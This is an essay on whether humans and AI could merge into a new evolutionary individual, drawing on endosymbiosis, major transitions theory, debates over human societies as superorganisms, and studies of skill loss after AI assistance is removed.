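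This pattern gives us reason to ask whether people in large societies have become simpler, but it is not enough to establish whether a transition has taken place. McShea notes that parasites, pets and extreme specialists must also undergo some machinification when their surroundings become stable. People could lose skills to AI in the same way without becoming parts of a new individual.

### Why parts rarely leave

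Losing independence is usually permanent, partly because a part cannot regain its lost functions one at a time. Getting back one missing gene would not help a mitochondrion that still lacked hundreds of others, so selection could not easily build up the full set.

The whole can become just as dependent on its parts. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, compare the process to what can happen after a cell accidentally duplicates a gene. If the original gene did two jobs, one copy may lose the ability to do the first and the other the ability to do the second. The cell then needs both copies to do what one gene did before. Similarly, the host stopped producing energy at its outer membrane once mitochondria were producing it, while mitochondria lost genes to the nucleus. Each partner then needed the other, whether or not either was better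 off than before.

Such ties can last a very long time. The water fern *Azolla* passes a photosynthetic bacterium from one generation to the next. *Evolution of molecular communication in the permanent Azolla symbiosis* (Büyüktaş, Lorberg and de Vries, 2025) reports that the partnership is at least 60 million years old and that no lineage is known to have permanently lost the bacterium. Karnkowska and Hampl knew of only two well-documented losses of plastids, the photosynthetic organelles of plants and algae, both in parasites. One parasite could rely on its host's metabolism, and the other had kept alternative versions of the necessary reactions elsewhere in its cells. In these cases, as in *Monocercomonoides*, the cell lost the organelle, and no mitochondrion or plastid is known to have returned to independent life.

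Looser unions do break up. *Evolution of Multicellular Complexity in The Dictyostelid Social Amoebas* mentions lineages that have abandoned multicellular life altogether. McShea cites a 2007 study that found as many decreases as increases in the number of levels of organisation. Lynch and colleagues cite research on the Q fever bacterium, which apparently descends from one that ticks inherited from their mothers. Joining a group is therefore often reversible, and reversal is rare mainly after the parts have lost the means to live alone.

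Cancer partly reverses the transition to multicellular life, even in a well-integrated body. The body cannot take away its cells' ability to divide, because it needs new cells for growth and repair. Mutations sometimes free a cell from the controls on division. Its descendants then accumulate different mutations, divide at different rates and pass the differences on, so they again meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They can evolve in their own right, but they still depend on the body. A tumour needs the body's blood supply and usually dies with the body. Even the few cancers that spread between animals need a host to live in.

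Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues group cancer with selfish genes and with workers that lay their own eggs. All three threaten the larger unit and have led to the evolution of policing, which uses up resources. So even very old wholes do not fully control their parts.

### Partnership or captivity?

Dependence is poor evidence that two partners benefit each other. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* describes cells that came to depend on parasitic bacteria several years after researchers infected them. Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, calls such relationships addictive. A microbe takes over or becomes involved in one of the host's basic processes, creating a need that did not exist before. The host then dies if it loses the microbe, and an observer could easily conclude that the microbe had been helping all along.

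Sometimes the host exploits the microbe. The single-celled *Paramecium* captures *Chlorella* algae, uses the food they make by photosynthesis, and limits their numbers. *Bodo saltans (Kinetoplastida) is dependent on a novel Paracaedibacter-like endosymbiont* notes that the algae reproduce faster outside the host than inside it. This looks much more like captivity than partnership. Such exploitation may be more common than the research suggests, because biologists seldom check how the microbe fares. *Experimental Evolution as an Underutilized Tool for Studying Beneficial Animal–Microbe Interactions* notes that many studies have shown microbes benefiting their hosts, but few have shown hosts benefiting their microbes.

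Lynch and colleagues argue that exploitation usually runs the other way, from the symbiont to the host. In their mathematical model, a host and its symbionts already depend on each other completely, but the symbionts can evolve to give the host more or take more from it. Each step towards giving multiplies the host's fitness by *e*^α and the symbiont's by *e*^−β. Selection among symbionts within a host therefore favours those that take more, while selection among hosts favours symbionts that give more.

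Suppose first that the symbionts' behaviour makes no difference to the host's fitness, so that α is zero. Symbionts pass only from parent to offspring, and mutations in both directions are equally common. The expected share of sites in the symbiont's genome that carry the giving version is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(2*K*β)),

where *K* is the number of symbionts in each host. If β is 0.001, this share is 45 per cent with 100 symbionts per host, 12 per cent with 1,000 and practically zero with 10,000. In a small group, chance largely overrides the advantage of taking. In a large group, selection is much more effective.

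Movement between hosts has a similar effect. If 1,000 hosts have 100 symbionts each, and each host receives one symbiont from elsewhere every generation, the share falls from 45 to about 1.5 per cent. Symbionts that take more can then spread through the whole population instead of staying in one line of hosts.

When giving does help the host, selection among hosts can reverse the result. But this requires a large enough host population and works best when symbionts pass only from parent to offspring. In many other conditions, the host also evolves to take from the symbiont and ends up no better off than before they began to evolve together. Lynch and colleagues conclude that a host can benefit from enslaving a symbiont only in a narrow range of circumstances.

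Lynch and colleagues doubt the view, held by many biologists, that energy from mitochondria made complex cells possible. They argue that many features of complex cells seem to be older than mitochondria, that complex cells are less able to produce new biomass, and that the first mitochondrion may have been a parasite. *Organellar Evolution* also traces mitochondria to a parasite, and traces plastids to prey that the host failed to digest. It does not regard a benefit to the host as the driving force in either case.

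Unions that began as exploitation did not necessarily stay that way. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024), in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, agree that new endosymbionts tend to be parasitic, but add that transmission from parent to offspring favours evolution towards mutual benefit. Some unions have also opened up new ways of life. *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis* gives the example of coral reefs, which depend on a partnership between animals and algae. Lynch and colleagues also accept that a union can let two species live where neither could before.

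The answer also depends on how one measures success. *In the beginning was the word* compares the origin of plastids to the domestication of farm animals, which are far more numerous than they would have been without people. Measured by numbers, mitochondria have done extremely well, since most human cells contain hundreds or thousands of them, but they have done very badly if success means independence. The evidence is enough to reject the inference from dependence to mutual benefit, but not to show that mitochondria would have been better off alone, because there are no free-living mitochondria to compare them with.

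The main results of Lynch and colleagues' model are not based on data from real organisms, and the model assumes that helping a partner always puts the helper at a proportional disadvantage. Still, it identifies conditions that would matter for a human–AI composite. An AI that passed only from parent to child, as in Rainey's thought experiment, would have the form of inheritance most favourable to people. AI that spread freely between users would resemble symbionts that move between hosts. The model predicts more exploitation when symbionts change faster than hosts, and AI changes much faster than humans do.

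### Limits of the comparison

The familiar transitions are a small and biased sample. *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* lists only five kinds of organelle that began as symbionts, plus a few possible cases. One of the five arose in the amoeba *Paulinella*, which acquired photosynthesis independently of plants about 120 million years ago, according to *Why is primary endosymbiosis so rare?* Simple multicellular life has arisen many times, but *A nonadaptive explanation for macroevolutionary patterns in the evolution of complex multicellularity* (Bingham and Ratcliff, 2024) counts only five origins of large organisms with many specialised cell types.

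Biologists chose these cases because the unions lasted. An early cell that took in a bacterium and died a week later left no descendants to study, and neither did a partnership that dissolved after a thousand years. The surviving cases show what tends to happen to parts once a union is permanent. We can't tell from them how likely a new union is to become permanent, because the mitochondrion would look the same even if only one attempt in a million had succeeded.

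Another difference is that mitochondria lost their genes over an enormous number of short generations, whereas people can lose skills within a lifetime. Their children can learn those skills if someone still teaches them or has written them down, but a mitochondrion has no comparable way to recover a missing gene.

Unlike the bacteria that became mitochondria, people can foresee the outcome, agree on rules and decide to stay out. They could, for example, require hospitals to keep staff who can work without AI, or forbid systems that a user cannot replace. No part in an earlier transition had such protections, so the biological record probably overstates how far people would have to give way. But these powers are useful only while people can still manage without the system. If a city could no longer run its water supply without an AI, its residents could vote to switch the AI off, but they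 would have to train engineers before they could do so safely.

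## Whether human societies are already such wholes

People already depend on one another for food, safety and knowledge. If human societies are evolutionary individuals with people as their parts, AI might only complete a transition that began long ago. Several researchers think such a transition has happened or is under way. Sceptics reply that societies lack most of the features that made earlier wholes into individuals, above all regular reproduction.

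Both sides accept that people cooperate to an unusual degree. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* lists features that humans have in common with past transitions, including getting food together, sharing risk, helping others raise children and taking on specialised roles.

### A transition that may have stalled

In 2007 the biologist Stephen Stearns asked whether humans had stalled part way through a transition from individual to group. As Waring and Wood summarise the reasoning in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, migration mixes the genes of neighbouring groups, so the groups differ too little for strong genetic selection between them. Trade also makes the groups depend on each other. On this view, people acquired some features of a larger whole, but the conditions for acquiring the rest weakened.

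Economist Timothy Waring and ecologist Zachary Wood, both at the University of Maine, think that cultural group selection overcomes this obstacle. People tend to copy the most common practices around them and punish rule-breakers. Groups can therefore keep different customs even while their genes mix, and groups with more effective customs can outlast or displace the others. Farming is one of their examples. The first generations of farmers had poorer health and nutrition than the people before them, yet organised and well-armed farming states spread across most of the world.

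Waring and Wood's 2021 paper *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* concluded that human inheritance is shifting from genes to culture, which entails a shift from the genetic individual to the cultural group. They developed the idea in a 2025 paper in *BioScience*. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Waring says that human evolution "seems to be changing gears". According to Nautilus' *Has culture overtaken genes in human evolution*, they argue that a person's survival now depends more on hospitals, schools and public health than on individual intelligence or genes. They suggest that societies could eventually become "superorganisms" that adapt through cultural change.

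Part of their case is about speed. They use a standard formula for how fast a trait changes under selection:

Δ*Z* = *h*²*S* / *G*

Here Δ*Z* is the change in the trait's average over time, *h*² is the share of its variation that people inherit, *S* measures how strongly selection favours some versions, and *G* is the length of a generation. Suppose *h*² is 0.3 and *S* is 2 units for both a genetic trait and a cultural practice. With a generation of 25 years, the genetic trait changes by 0.024 units a year. If people learn the practice and teach it to others within a year, it changes by 0.6 units a year, 25 times as fast.

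Culture can adapt faster than genes, but a skill can spread quickly from person to person without any competition between groups. Waring and Wood therefore propose two separate measures of the transition. The first is the share of the differences in people's traits that comes from culture rather than genes. The second is the share of the differences in people's fitness that comes from the groups they belong to. If every adult in one village raises three children and every adult in another raises one, the second measure is 100 per cent. If the two villages have the same average and only families within them differ, it is zero.

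The fitness measure would be useful, but it cannot distinguish a well-organised village from a lucky one. A village on fertile land would score high because of the land, and so would the rabbits living there. A high score would show that belonging to the village affects people's success, but not that the village produces new villages like itself.

### Early hunters and their traditions

Davison and Michod (2023), in *Steps to individuality in biology and culture*, look for a completed transition much further back. They start from a sequence of steps they find in biological transitions. Groups form, members cooperate, something limits the conflict among them, and the members divide the work. The group's fitness then separates from that of its members, and offspring groups inherit traits of the whole group.

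Living green algae illustrate the sequence. *Chlamydomonas* is normally a single cell, but its cells form clumps when predators are present, and the predators have trouble eating anything so large. *Volvox*, a relative, always forms colonies. Most of its cells swim and never reproduce, while a few large ones produce the next colonies.

Davison and Michod then apply the steps to the period when handaxes began to replace simpler stone tools, about 1.7 million years ago. Eating large animals required several traditions at once: finding suitable stone, making tools, obtaining a carcass and cutting it up. Toolmaking alone would have been less useful and less likely to last, so Davison and Michod suggest its success came to depend on the whole set. Because humans imitate each other closely, they could also pass on the set intact. Chimpanzees have traditions too, but many of these work without the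 others.

From this they conclude that a transition did occur and joined people and their linked traditions into a new "bio-cultural individual". They also acknowledge that they are not cultural anthropologists, that the boundaries of such an individual need clarifying, and that nothing in it clearly corresponds to *Volvox*'s division into swimming and reproductive cells.

Nejad Kourki (2025) objects in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* that a tradition is more like a trait than an individual. Hunting is something people do, much as nest-building is something birds do. This seems right, because even if selection preserved whole sets of hunting traditions, the hunters still had children of their own, and a hunter who moved to another band could learn its methods.

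Supporters of a human transition also disagree widely about when it took place. In their introduction to the journal issue on the subject, Yohay Carmel, an environmental scientist at the Technion in Israel, and his colleagues describe one model that dates it to more than 500,000 years ago, and possibly two million. They also describe two articles that place it at the start of farming. Carmel himself thinks it is happening now.

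### Carmel's three criteria

In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) tests the idea against 12,000 years of archaeology and history. The criteria come from an earlier study in which Carmel and Ayelet Shavit compared the origins of many-celled organisms and insect colonies. Size is the number of units in the whole. Specialisation is the variety of their roles, which for people means the number of occupations. Inseparability means that individuals or small groups cannot survive and reproduce in complete isolation from the whole.

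Size and specialisation have both risen enormously.

| Society | Date | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | Before about 15,000 years ago | 25–40 in a band, with several bands in a tribe | 2–4 |
| Natufian settlements in the Levant | 15,000–12,000 years ago | A few thousand across the region | No sign of an increase |
| Uruk in Mesopotamia | From about 5,800 years ago | About 90,000 at its peak, with the surrounding land | More than 10 |
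| Egypt | 5,100–3,900 years ago | 0.9 million at unification | More than 60 by the end of this period |
| Roman Empire | About 2,000 years ago | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| Modern states | Today | More than a billion in the largest | Thousands |

Carmel records only new highs in the population of the largest state, so the figures could not have fallen even if many societies had shrunk or collapsed. Still, growth from hundreds of people to more than a billion is far too large to be a product of the method.

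The evidence for inseparability is much weaker. Carmel has no data on how often small groups left ancient societies and survived in isolation, and infers from the rise of specialised work that this became nearly impossible once there were cities. The inference is plausible, because a potter and a clerk who left Uruk would have lacked most of the skills they needed, whereas Polynesian farmers settled Easter Island. But if inseparability is inferred from specialisation, it can't count as independent evidence for a transition.

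People can also need some society without needing a particular one. A potter from Uruk could move to another city, whereas a mitochondrion cannot leave its cell and live in another. Dependence on a group does not make the group an individual, as with the sexual populations that Jablonka and Lamb discuss.

Human societies differ most from biological wholes in reproduction. In the organisms and insect colonies that Carmel studied, the first specialisation was between members that reproduced and members that did not, and it appeared in groups of only hundreds. Human societies of more than a few thousand people all have specialised occupations, but even those of more than a billion have no reproductive caste. Drawing on the biologist Eva Jablonka, Carmel argues that genetic evolution can build a larger whole only if some lower-level units die out and some wholes out-reproduce others, whereas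 a society can become more complex when its members change their behaviour.

That may explain the mismatch, but it also removes the clearest biological sign of a transition, so the hypothesis needs other tests. Carmel predicts that as societies become more complex, they will regulate their members more, meet more of their basic needs, win a larger share of legal conflicts with them, and better protect population size against the climate. Researchers could test the first prediction by counting new regulations per year, for example. But all four trends could appear in any state that became richer and more bureaucratic.

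The prediction about control may also be wrong. Nejad Kourki cites work by David Graeber and David Wengrow on early cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, which had sophisticated social systems with less rule from above. If they are right, a society can become more complex without taking much freedom from its members.

### Overlapping groups and changeable jobs

The main source of the case against a human transition is *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (McShea, 2023), which argues that human societies don't resemble the wholes that earlier transitions produced. This claim is narrower than Carmel and colleagues suggest when they introduce the article. McShea takes no firm position on whether societies have become individuals and does not address the possibility of an unfinished transition.

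One reason is that human groups overlap too much. Before selection can turn a group into an individual, the group has to be distinct, with members more strongly connected to each other than to outsiders. A liver cell belongs to one liver in one body, but a person may belong to a family, a tennis club, a university department and a school board, each with different members. Families and professions also extend across towns and countries. Evidence from colonies of sea animals supports McShea here, because their members tend not to divide the work when they are very closely connected.

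Another reason is that people can easily change roles. A firefighter can become a pianist, but a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* identifies the most important threshold as the point at which some members develop irreversibly into physical helpers, and no group of people has crossed it.

The lack of reproductive specialists may also limit how far other kinds of specialisation can go. McShea describes a model by Carl Simpson in which a few dedicated reproducers found each new colony, so defective members of the old colony are unlikely to be passed on. The other members can then specialise in other tasks. Corals have neither reproductive specialists nor much other division of labour, while bryozoans have both, and Simpson found the same pattern across thousands of social or colonial species. Human societies fit this pattern poorly,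 because almost any small group of people that includes some women could found a new society, yet people have thousands of occupations.

McShea calls much of the argument impressionistic and says that researchers could test it, for instance by mapping who interacts with whom and calculating how distinct a family or a nation is compared with a cell in a body. Until someone does this, the contrast with biology is clear for permanent physical roles but less certain for group boundaries. A remote village with little outside contact might prove quite distinct.

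### Did human brains shrink?

McShea also expects the parts of a well-established whole to lose parts of their own, as cells and mitochondria did. No one has formally studied whether this has happened in humans. People have certainly lost nowhere near as much as the cells that carry sugar through a plant, which have hardly any internal structures left and rely on neighbouring cells to supply them. McShea adds that a person can, at least physically, survive alone in the wild, which no cell of the human body is known to be able to do.

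The best candidate for such a loss is a reduction in brain size. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021), Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls and concluded that human brains shrank within the last 3,000 years. They suggested that people could manage with smaller brains once they shared knowledge, stored it outside their heads and made decisions as groups. They used ants as a model for how social life can affect brain size.

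Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski re-examined the data in 2022 and found no such reduction. More than half of the skulls in the data came from roughly the last hundred years, so few came from the period when complex societies arose. In their analysis, average brain size had been stable for about 300,000 years. DeSilva's group replied in 2023 that several independent lines of evidence show a reduction in the last 10,000 years, but encouraged further work on its timing and cause.

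The dispute therefore remains open, and even a clear reduction in brain size would be weak evidence of a transition. McShea's measure is the number of kinds of parts, and a smaller brain may have the same kinds of parts as a larger one. A better test would compare populations. If complex societies caused brains to shrink, they should have shrunk early where cities arose early, and late or not at all among people who kept living in small bands.

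### Do societies have offspring?

Nejad Kourki regards McShea's remaining reason, which concerns reproduction, as the decisive one. It depends on distinguishing three kinds of selection. Selection by persistence favors whatever lasts longest, such as a microbe that survives a drought inside a tough shell. Selection by growth favors whatever grows fastest, such as an aspen that spreads over a hillside by sending up new stems from its roots. Selection by reproduction favors whatever leaves the most surviving offspring.

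McShea argues that only reproduction is fast enough to build complex adaptations, because it tests many variants at once. If one beehive in 1,000 has a useful new trait, and each hive with the trait leaves two like itself every generation, all the hives could have it after ten generations, and any of them might add a further improvement. A single spreading aspen also changes, but it has to accumulate improvements within one slowly growing individual.

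Human societies mostly persist or grow. Rome grew when it conquered a province, but it did not produce a second Rome. Societies do sometimes split or found colonies, though McShea thinks most have left no daughter societies. Even Rainey agrees with the sceptics that human societies do not leave offspring that resemble them, as beehives do. Rainey compares one society expanding and replacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain. Rainey thinks a society could become like a beehive if a single line of people did all the reproducing, but considers this possibility infinitely remote and horrific.

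The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whose work Nejad Kourki cites, makes a similar case against cultural group selection among hunter-gatherers. Each community competed with only a few others and lasted a long time, yet people seem to have adapted quickly to new conditions. It is also unclear which groups were competing. People moved so freely between bands that the bands differed little. Larger groups with a shared language differed more, but they did not act as units.

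Some researchers have tried to describe how societies could reproduce. *The transition from animal to human culture* describes simulated communities that split in two, and measures heredity by how often a daughter community keeps institutions as complex as those of its parent. Such communities could evolve as units, but Nejad Kourki doubts that real communities were closed enough to do so, because people and ideas moved between them.

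The slow reproduction of societies may be a less serious problem than McShea suggests. If a society split once every 200 years, there would have been about 60 generations of societies since farming began. The bacterial mats in Hammerschmidt and colleagues' experiment became better at producing new mats in only ten generations. But the researchers enforced inheritance between mats, which nobody has done for societies, so weak inheritance is probably a bigger obstacle for societies than a shortage of generations.

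Nejad Kourki therefore accepts that culture has undergone major transitions in the broad sense but denies that any of them was a transition in individuality. The growth of large states may need a separate explanation. The historian Peter Turchin attributes it mainly to military inventions such as chariots and firearms, which allowed larger political units to form. Groups may also adopt customs because their neighbours reject them, which would make societies more distinct without any selection among them.

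### Selection without reproduction

A defender of the view that societies are individuals could answer that selection does not need reproduction. Some philosophers have argued this for years, and *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, Kulish and colleagues, 2026) supports it with computer simulations.

They replace heredity with what they call memory, meaning that the mix of types in a population stays fairly stable over time, whatever the cause. Memory can come from offspring resembling their parents, or from the surroundings, if existing units change them in ways that make more units of the same type likely to appear.

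The simulations contain two types of unit, A and B, neither of which can reproduce. The environment produces both, and every so often an extinction removes all of them. In the simplest version, the environment initially produces B twice as fast as A, which by itself would make A about a third of the units. But each A changes the environment so that it produces A faster, and this change survives the extinctions. With unlimited resources, A made up 83 per cent of the population after two extinctions, although no A had descended from another.

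The advantage had limits. In one version, B lasted twice as long as A, while A was twice as good at altering the environment, and the two types ended up about equally common. In another, the environment produced A in only one of 100 linked compartments. At each extinction, every unit had a 1 per cent chance of moving to a neighbouring compartment instead of disappearing. B again lasted twice as long but did not alter its surroundings. After 20 extinctions A was more common overall, and after 35 it had almost completely replaced B.

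Papale and colleagues say that social institutions and corporations may evolve in this way. For instance, companies of a certain kind might persuade governments to pass laws that make such companies easier to found. More of them would then appear, even if no company had founded another and all the original ones had closed.

These results weaken the sceptics' case in one respect. Nejad Kourki treats reproduction as a requirement for being a unit of selection, but the simulations show that selection can change how common different types are without reproduction. The fact that societies rarely have offspring is therefore not enough to rule them out as units of selection.

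Papale and colleagues do not answer McShea's argument about complex adaptations. Their model begins with two types and never adds a new one, so it shows how selection can favour one existing design over another, but not how it can improve a design step by step. They say that explaining new traits would require further modelling. The kind of selection they describe also needs a population large enough that chance does not dominate, and there have never been many large states at once. It could not act on the worldwide network that Carmel offers as another candidate for the largest society, because there is only one such network.

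Nor do the simulations show how people would become parts. The units in them never join together or lose any independence.

If people are not yet parts of their societies the way cells are parts of a body, there is no nearly finished transition for AI to complete.

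## Whether present human–AI ties meet the conditions

For a human–AI composite to qualify as an evolutionary individual itself, AI would have to affect how many children people have, and new composites would have to resemble the particular ones they came from. Growing dependence on AI is easier to observe than either condition, but it can arise even if neither is met.

### How many people use AI

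Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The share in the United States was 31.3 per cent. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next figures, gives 18.8 per cent worldwide for the second quarter, with 28.8 per cent in the global North and 16.2 per cent in the global South. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*.

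These figures include many users who could easily do without AI, such as someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, as well as programmers who can no longer work without it. By Microsoft's measure, about four in five working-age people did not use AI at all, so humanity as a whole does not yet depend on it. Researchers have to take AI away from users to find out whether they depend on it.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

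*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people that tested how people perform after AI help is removed. In the first, American adults worked through 15 fraction problems. About half of them had GPT-5, preloaded with the answers, in a sidebar for the first twelve. The researchers then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, the GPT-5 group solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

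The study's design probably caused part of that gap. The researchers dropped anyone who failed to solve at least three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying answers. The second experiment instead tested everyone beforehand. Among the 585 people analysed, the gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points (71 per cent against 77), which is the better estimate, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

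How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had scored similarly beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so asking for answers may not have caused the whole difference. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles and a simulated assistant. People who requested help did worse once the assistant was gone, but how much they kept reasoning themselves mattered more than how often they asked for help.

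These experiments lasted minutes, and in the fraction trials pay did not depend on correct answers. The people without AI had also just practised on problems that many of those with AI had skipped through. The results therefore show missed practice, and perhaps less willingness to try, more than the loss of an established skill.

Studies in schools suggest the same over longer periods. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which GPT-4 helped high school students during maths practice but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. A version designed to guide students reduced the harm. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises an OECD review that found several studies in which people did better while they had AI but gained no advantage, and sometimes did worse, after losing it. Evidence from ordinary workplaces is much more limited. In software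 engineering, it consists of industry usage data and programmers' self-reports, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

### The dispute over colonoscopy

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting adenomas in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 done without AI in the three months after.

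Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. If the decline is real, they lost some of a skill they already had, unlike the people in the fraction trials.

The patients also differed between the two periods. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and was slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after AI was introduced. But the comparison was not randomised, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that other differences between the patients remained. Zhou also notes that the study does not report withdrawal times. Doctors do most of their searching while they withdraw the instrument, so if they had begun to withdraw it faster for some unrelated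 reason, they would have found fewer adenomas.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also objects that neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly. The first point is weak because the average did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about a fifth is in proportion to the drop in the main measure, and the study may have been too small to confirm it. The second point is stronger, since the figure for advanced adenomas barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063. Either the doctors were missing mainly less serious growths or the later patients had fewer of them.

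The main contrary evidence is *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), which followed one centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers compared two similar groups totalling 4,712 patients. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept their higher detection rate, and the others showed no significant change. This study ran much longer than the Polish one, though practices at a single centre may be unusual.

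Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched the medical literature in the summer of 2026 and concluded, it seems rightly, that it does not establish how large or lasting any such harm is. A short-term decline among some experienced doctors is plausible, especially as Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far over the screen when AI was marking growths for them. But a general loss of the skill has not been established. Hospitals can also still stop using AI, as Zhou's own unit did after trying a system for three months and seeing no benefit.

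### Lost practice and inherited incapacity

Unused skills fade even when AI is not involved. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) sets its model using a pooled analysis of earlier research, which found almost no loss just after training but a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without use. A fall of that size would put an average person below roughly 92 per cent of people who had just finished training. Mental skills faded about twice as fast as physical ones. The same paper describes satellite navigation users whose spatial memory declined over three years in proportion to their use. The heavier users had not started with a worse sense of direction.

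People can usually regain a skill they have lost in this way. For doctors in training, *AI as Teammate* (2026) calls restoring the practice that AI displaced a straightforward remedy in principle. And if a doctor loses a skill, her children are still born just as able to learn it.

Relaxed selection could make an incapacity hereditary, but only over many generations. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so people have had chatbots for about a sixth of one human generation. Any current dependence must have come from habit, training and the way organisations arrange work.

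Such dependence could still be very hard to reverse. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who do a task either alone or with AI and tend to copy peers who do better. Their skill rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 with reliance on AI. Work done alone has a value equal to the person's skill, while work done with AI has a fixed value *b*, whoever does it.

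A population of experts takes up AI only if *b* is greater than 1, meaning that AI beats an expert. But once everyone uses AI, the population goes back to working alone only if *b* falls below a much lower threshold (0.32 at the model's usual settings). Between the two values, people keep doing whatever they already do. A period of cheap AI can therefore leave a population reliant on it after prices return to normal.

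The thresholds differ because anyone who gives up AI after long use starts with almost no skill. At the usual settings, their skill after *t* periods of practice is

*s* = 1 − *e*^(−0.2*t*),

where one period is the average time between occasions when a person reconsiders how to work. If AI-assisted work is worth 0.6, catching up takes about 4.6 periods. Meanwhile the person keeps seeing AI users who do better, and the model's equations imply that only about 6 per cent hold out that long. Lambiotte finds that the threshold for return depends on how fast people relearn, whatever the speed at which they forget. Retraining would therefore make it easier to leave.

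The model is not fitted to data on real workers, and it assumes that AI-assisted work is worth the same whether or not the user is skilled. It still suggests that a society could lock itself into AI without any evolutionary transition, because everyone in the model can become an expert again and nobody has children.

### What AI needs from people

Every AI system depends on human labour and would eventually stop without it. People manufacture the chips, build the data centres, keep the power on and replace the parts that fail.

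AI does not depend on any particular user. A mitochondrion dies with its cell, but a model keeps answering everyone else when one family cancels its subscription. AI does need an industrial workforce and enough paying customers, but these could be entirely different people from the ones whose families would supposedly merge with it.

Partners in a lasting union also tend to achieve things together that neither could achieve alone, and the evidence that humans and AI do this is mixed. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors with AI found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of colonoscopies and doctors without it in 36.7 per cent. Sánchez describes a trial with written medical cases in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, doctors without it scored 74 per cent, and GPT-4 by itself scored 92 per cent. Even with a model that is now old, the pair did worse than the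 AI alone. If selection favoured only good diagnosis in cases like these, it would not favour keeping the doctor.

### Partners and births

The evidence that AI affects reproduction is very weak. Rainey gave no measurements to support the claim that phone apps already influence people's choice of partner, and no study appears to have compared births among users of different AI systems.

Dating apps probably affect who meets whom, because they choose which profiles to show. But an app could change who has children together without changing how many children anyone has. If every couple still had two, no human–AI composite would leave more offspring than another. Even an app that led people to have larger families would not create that difference if everybody used the same version. Some versions would have to lead to more children than others.

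Researchers have measured AI's effects on health much better, but many of these effects come too late in life to have much effect on how many children people have. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Most women who attend breast screening have already had their children, and the median age of the colonoscopy patients in the Polish study was 61. Earlier detection may still let some of these people live longer and help with their grandchildren.

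Simply comparing the birth rates of AI users and non-users would be misleading. AI use is higher in rich countries, where birth rates were low long before chatbots existed, so AI users would probably have fewer children on average even if AI had no effect. A convincing study would need similar people who happened to receive different AI systems. It would have to follow them until they had finished having children, which would take decades, longer than most AI products last.

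### Where a child's AI comes from

Present human–AI ties fail most clearly on heredity at the level of the human–AI composite. A few companies supply the models that most people use, and they update each model for all its users at once. In the terms of *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, these models last without leaving descendants. A teenager who opens a chatbot today gets the current version, which is no more like the one her mother used at university than the one the neighbours used.

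Parents do pass a little on to their children. Rainey notes that parents often hand down a phone with its apps and information still on it, and that a child with a new phone is likely to get the parents' apps and subscriptions. A shared account might also keep a family's preferences and old conversations. These could make one family's AI slightly different from another's, but the underlying model would be the same, and the child could delete what the parents passed down.

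Central supply probably reduces variation as well. Lambiotte cites research in which people's work becomes more alike when they use AI. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) mentions evidence that language is becoming more uniform too. If people who use the same model come to write and decide in similar ways, selection has less variation to act on.

People and AI now adapt to each other in a way that Solé and colleagues compare to Lamarckian evolution. People adjust their habits to AI, and these changes then feed into the training and design of later systems. Solé and colleagues think the two could begin to coevolve in a Darwinian way if AI gained real agency and began to evolve autonomously.

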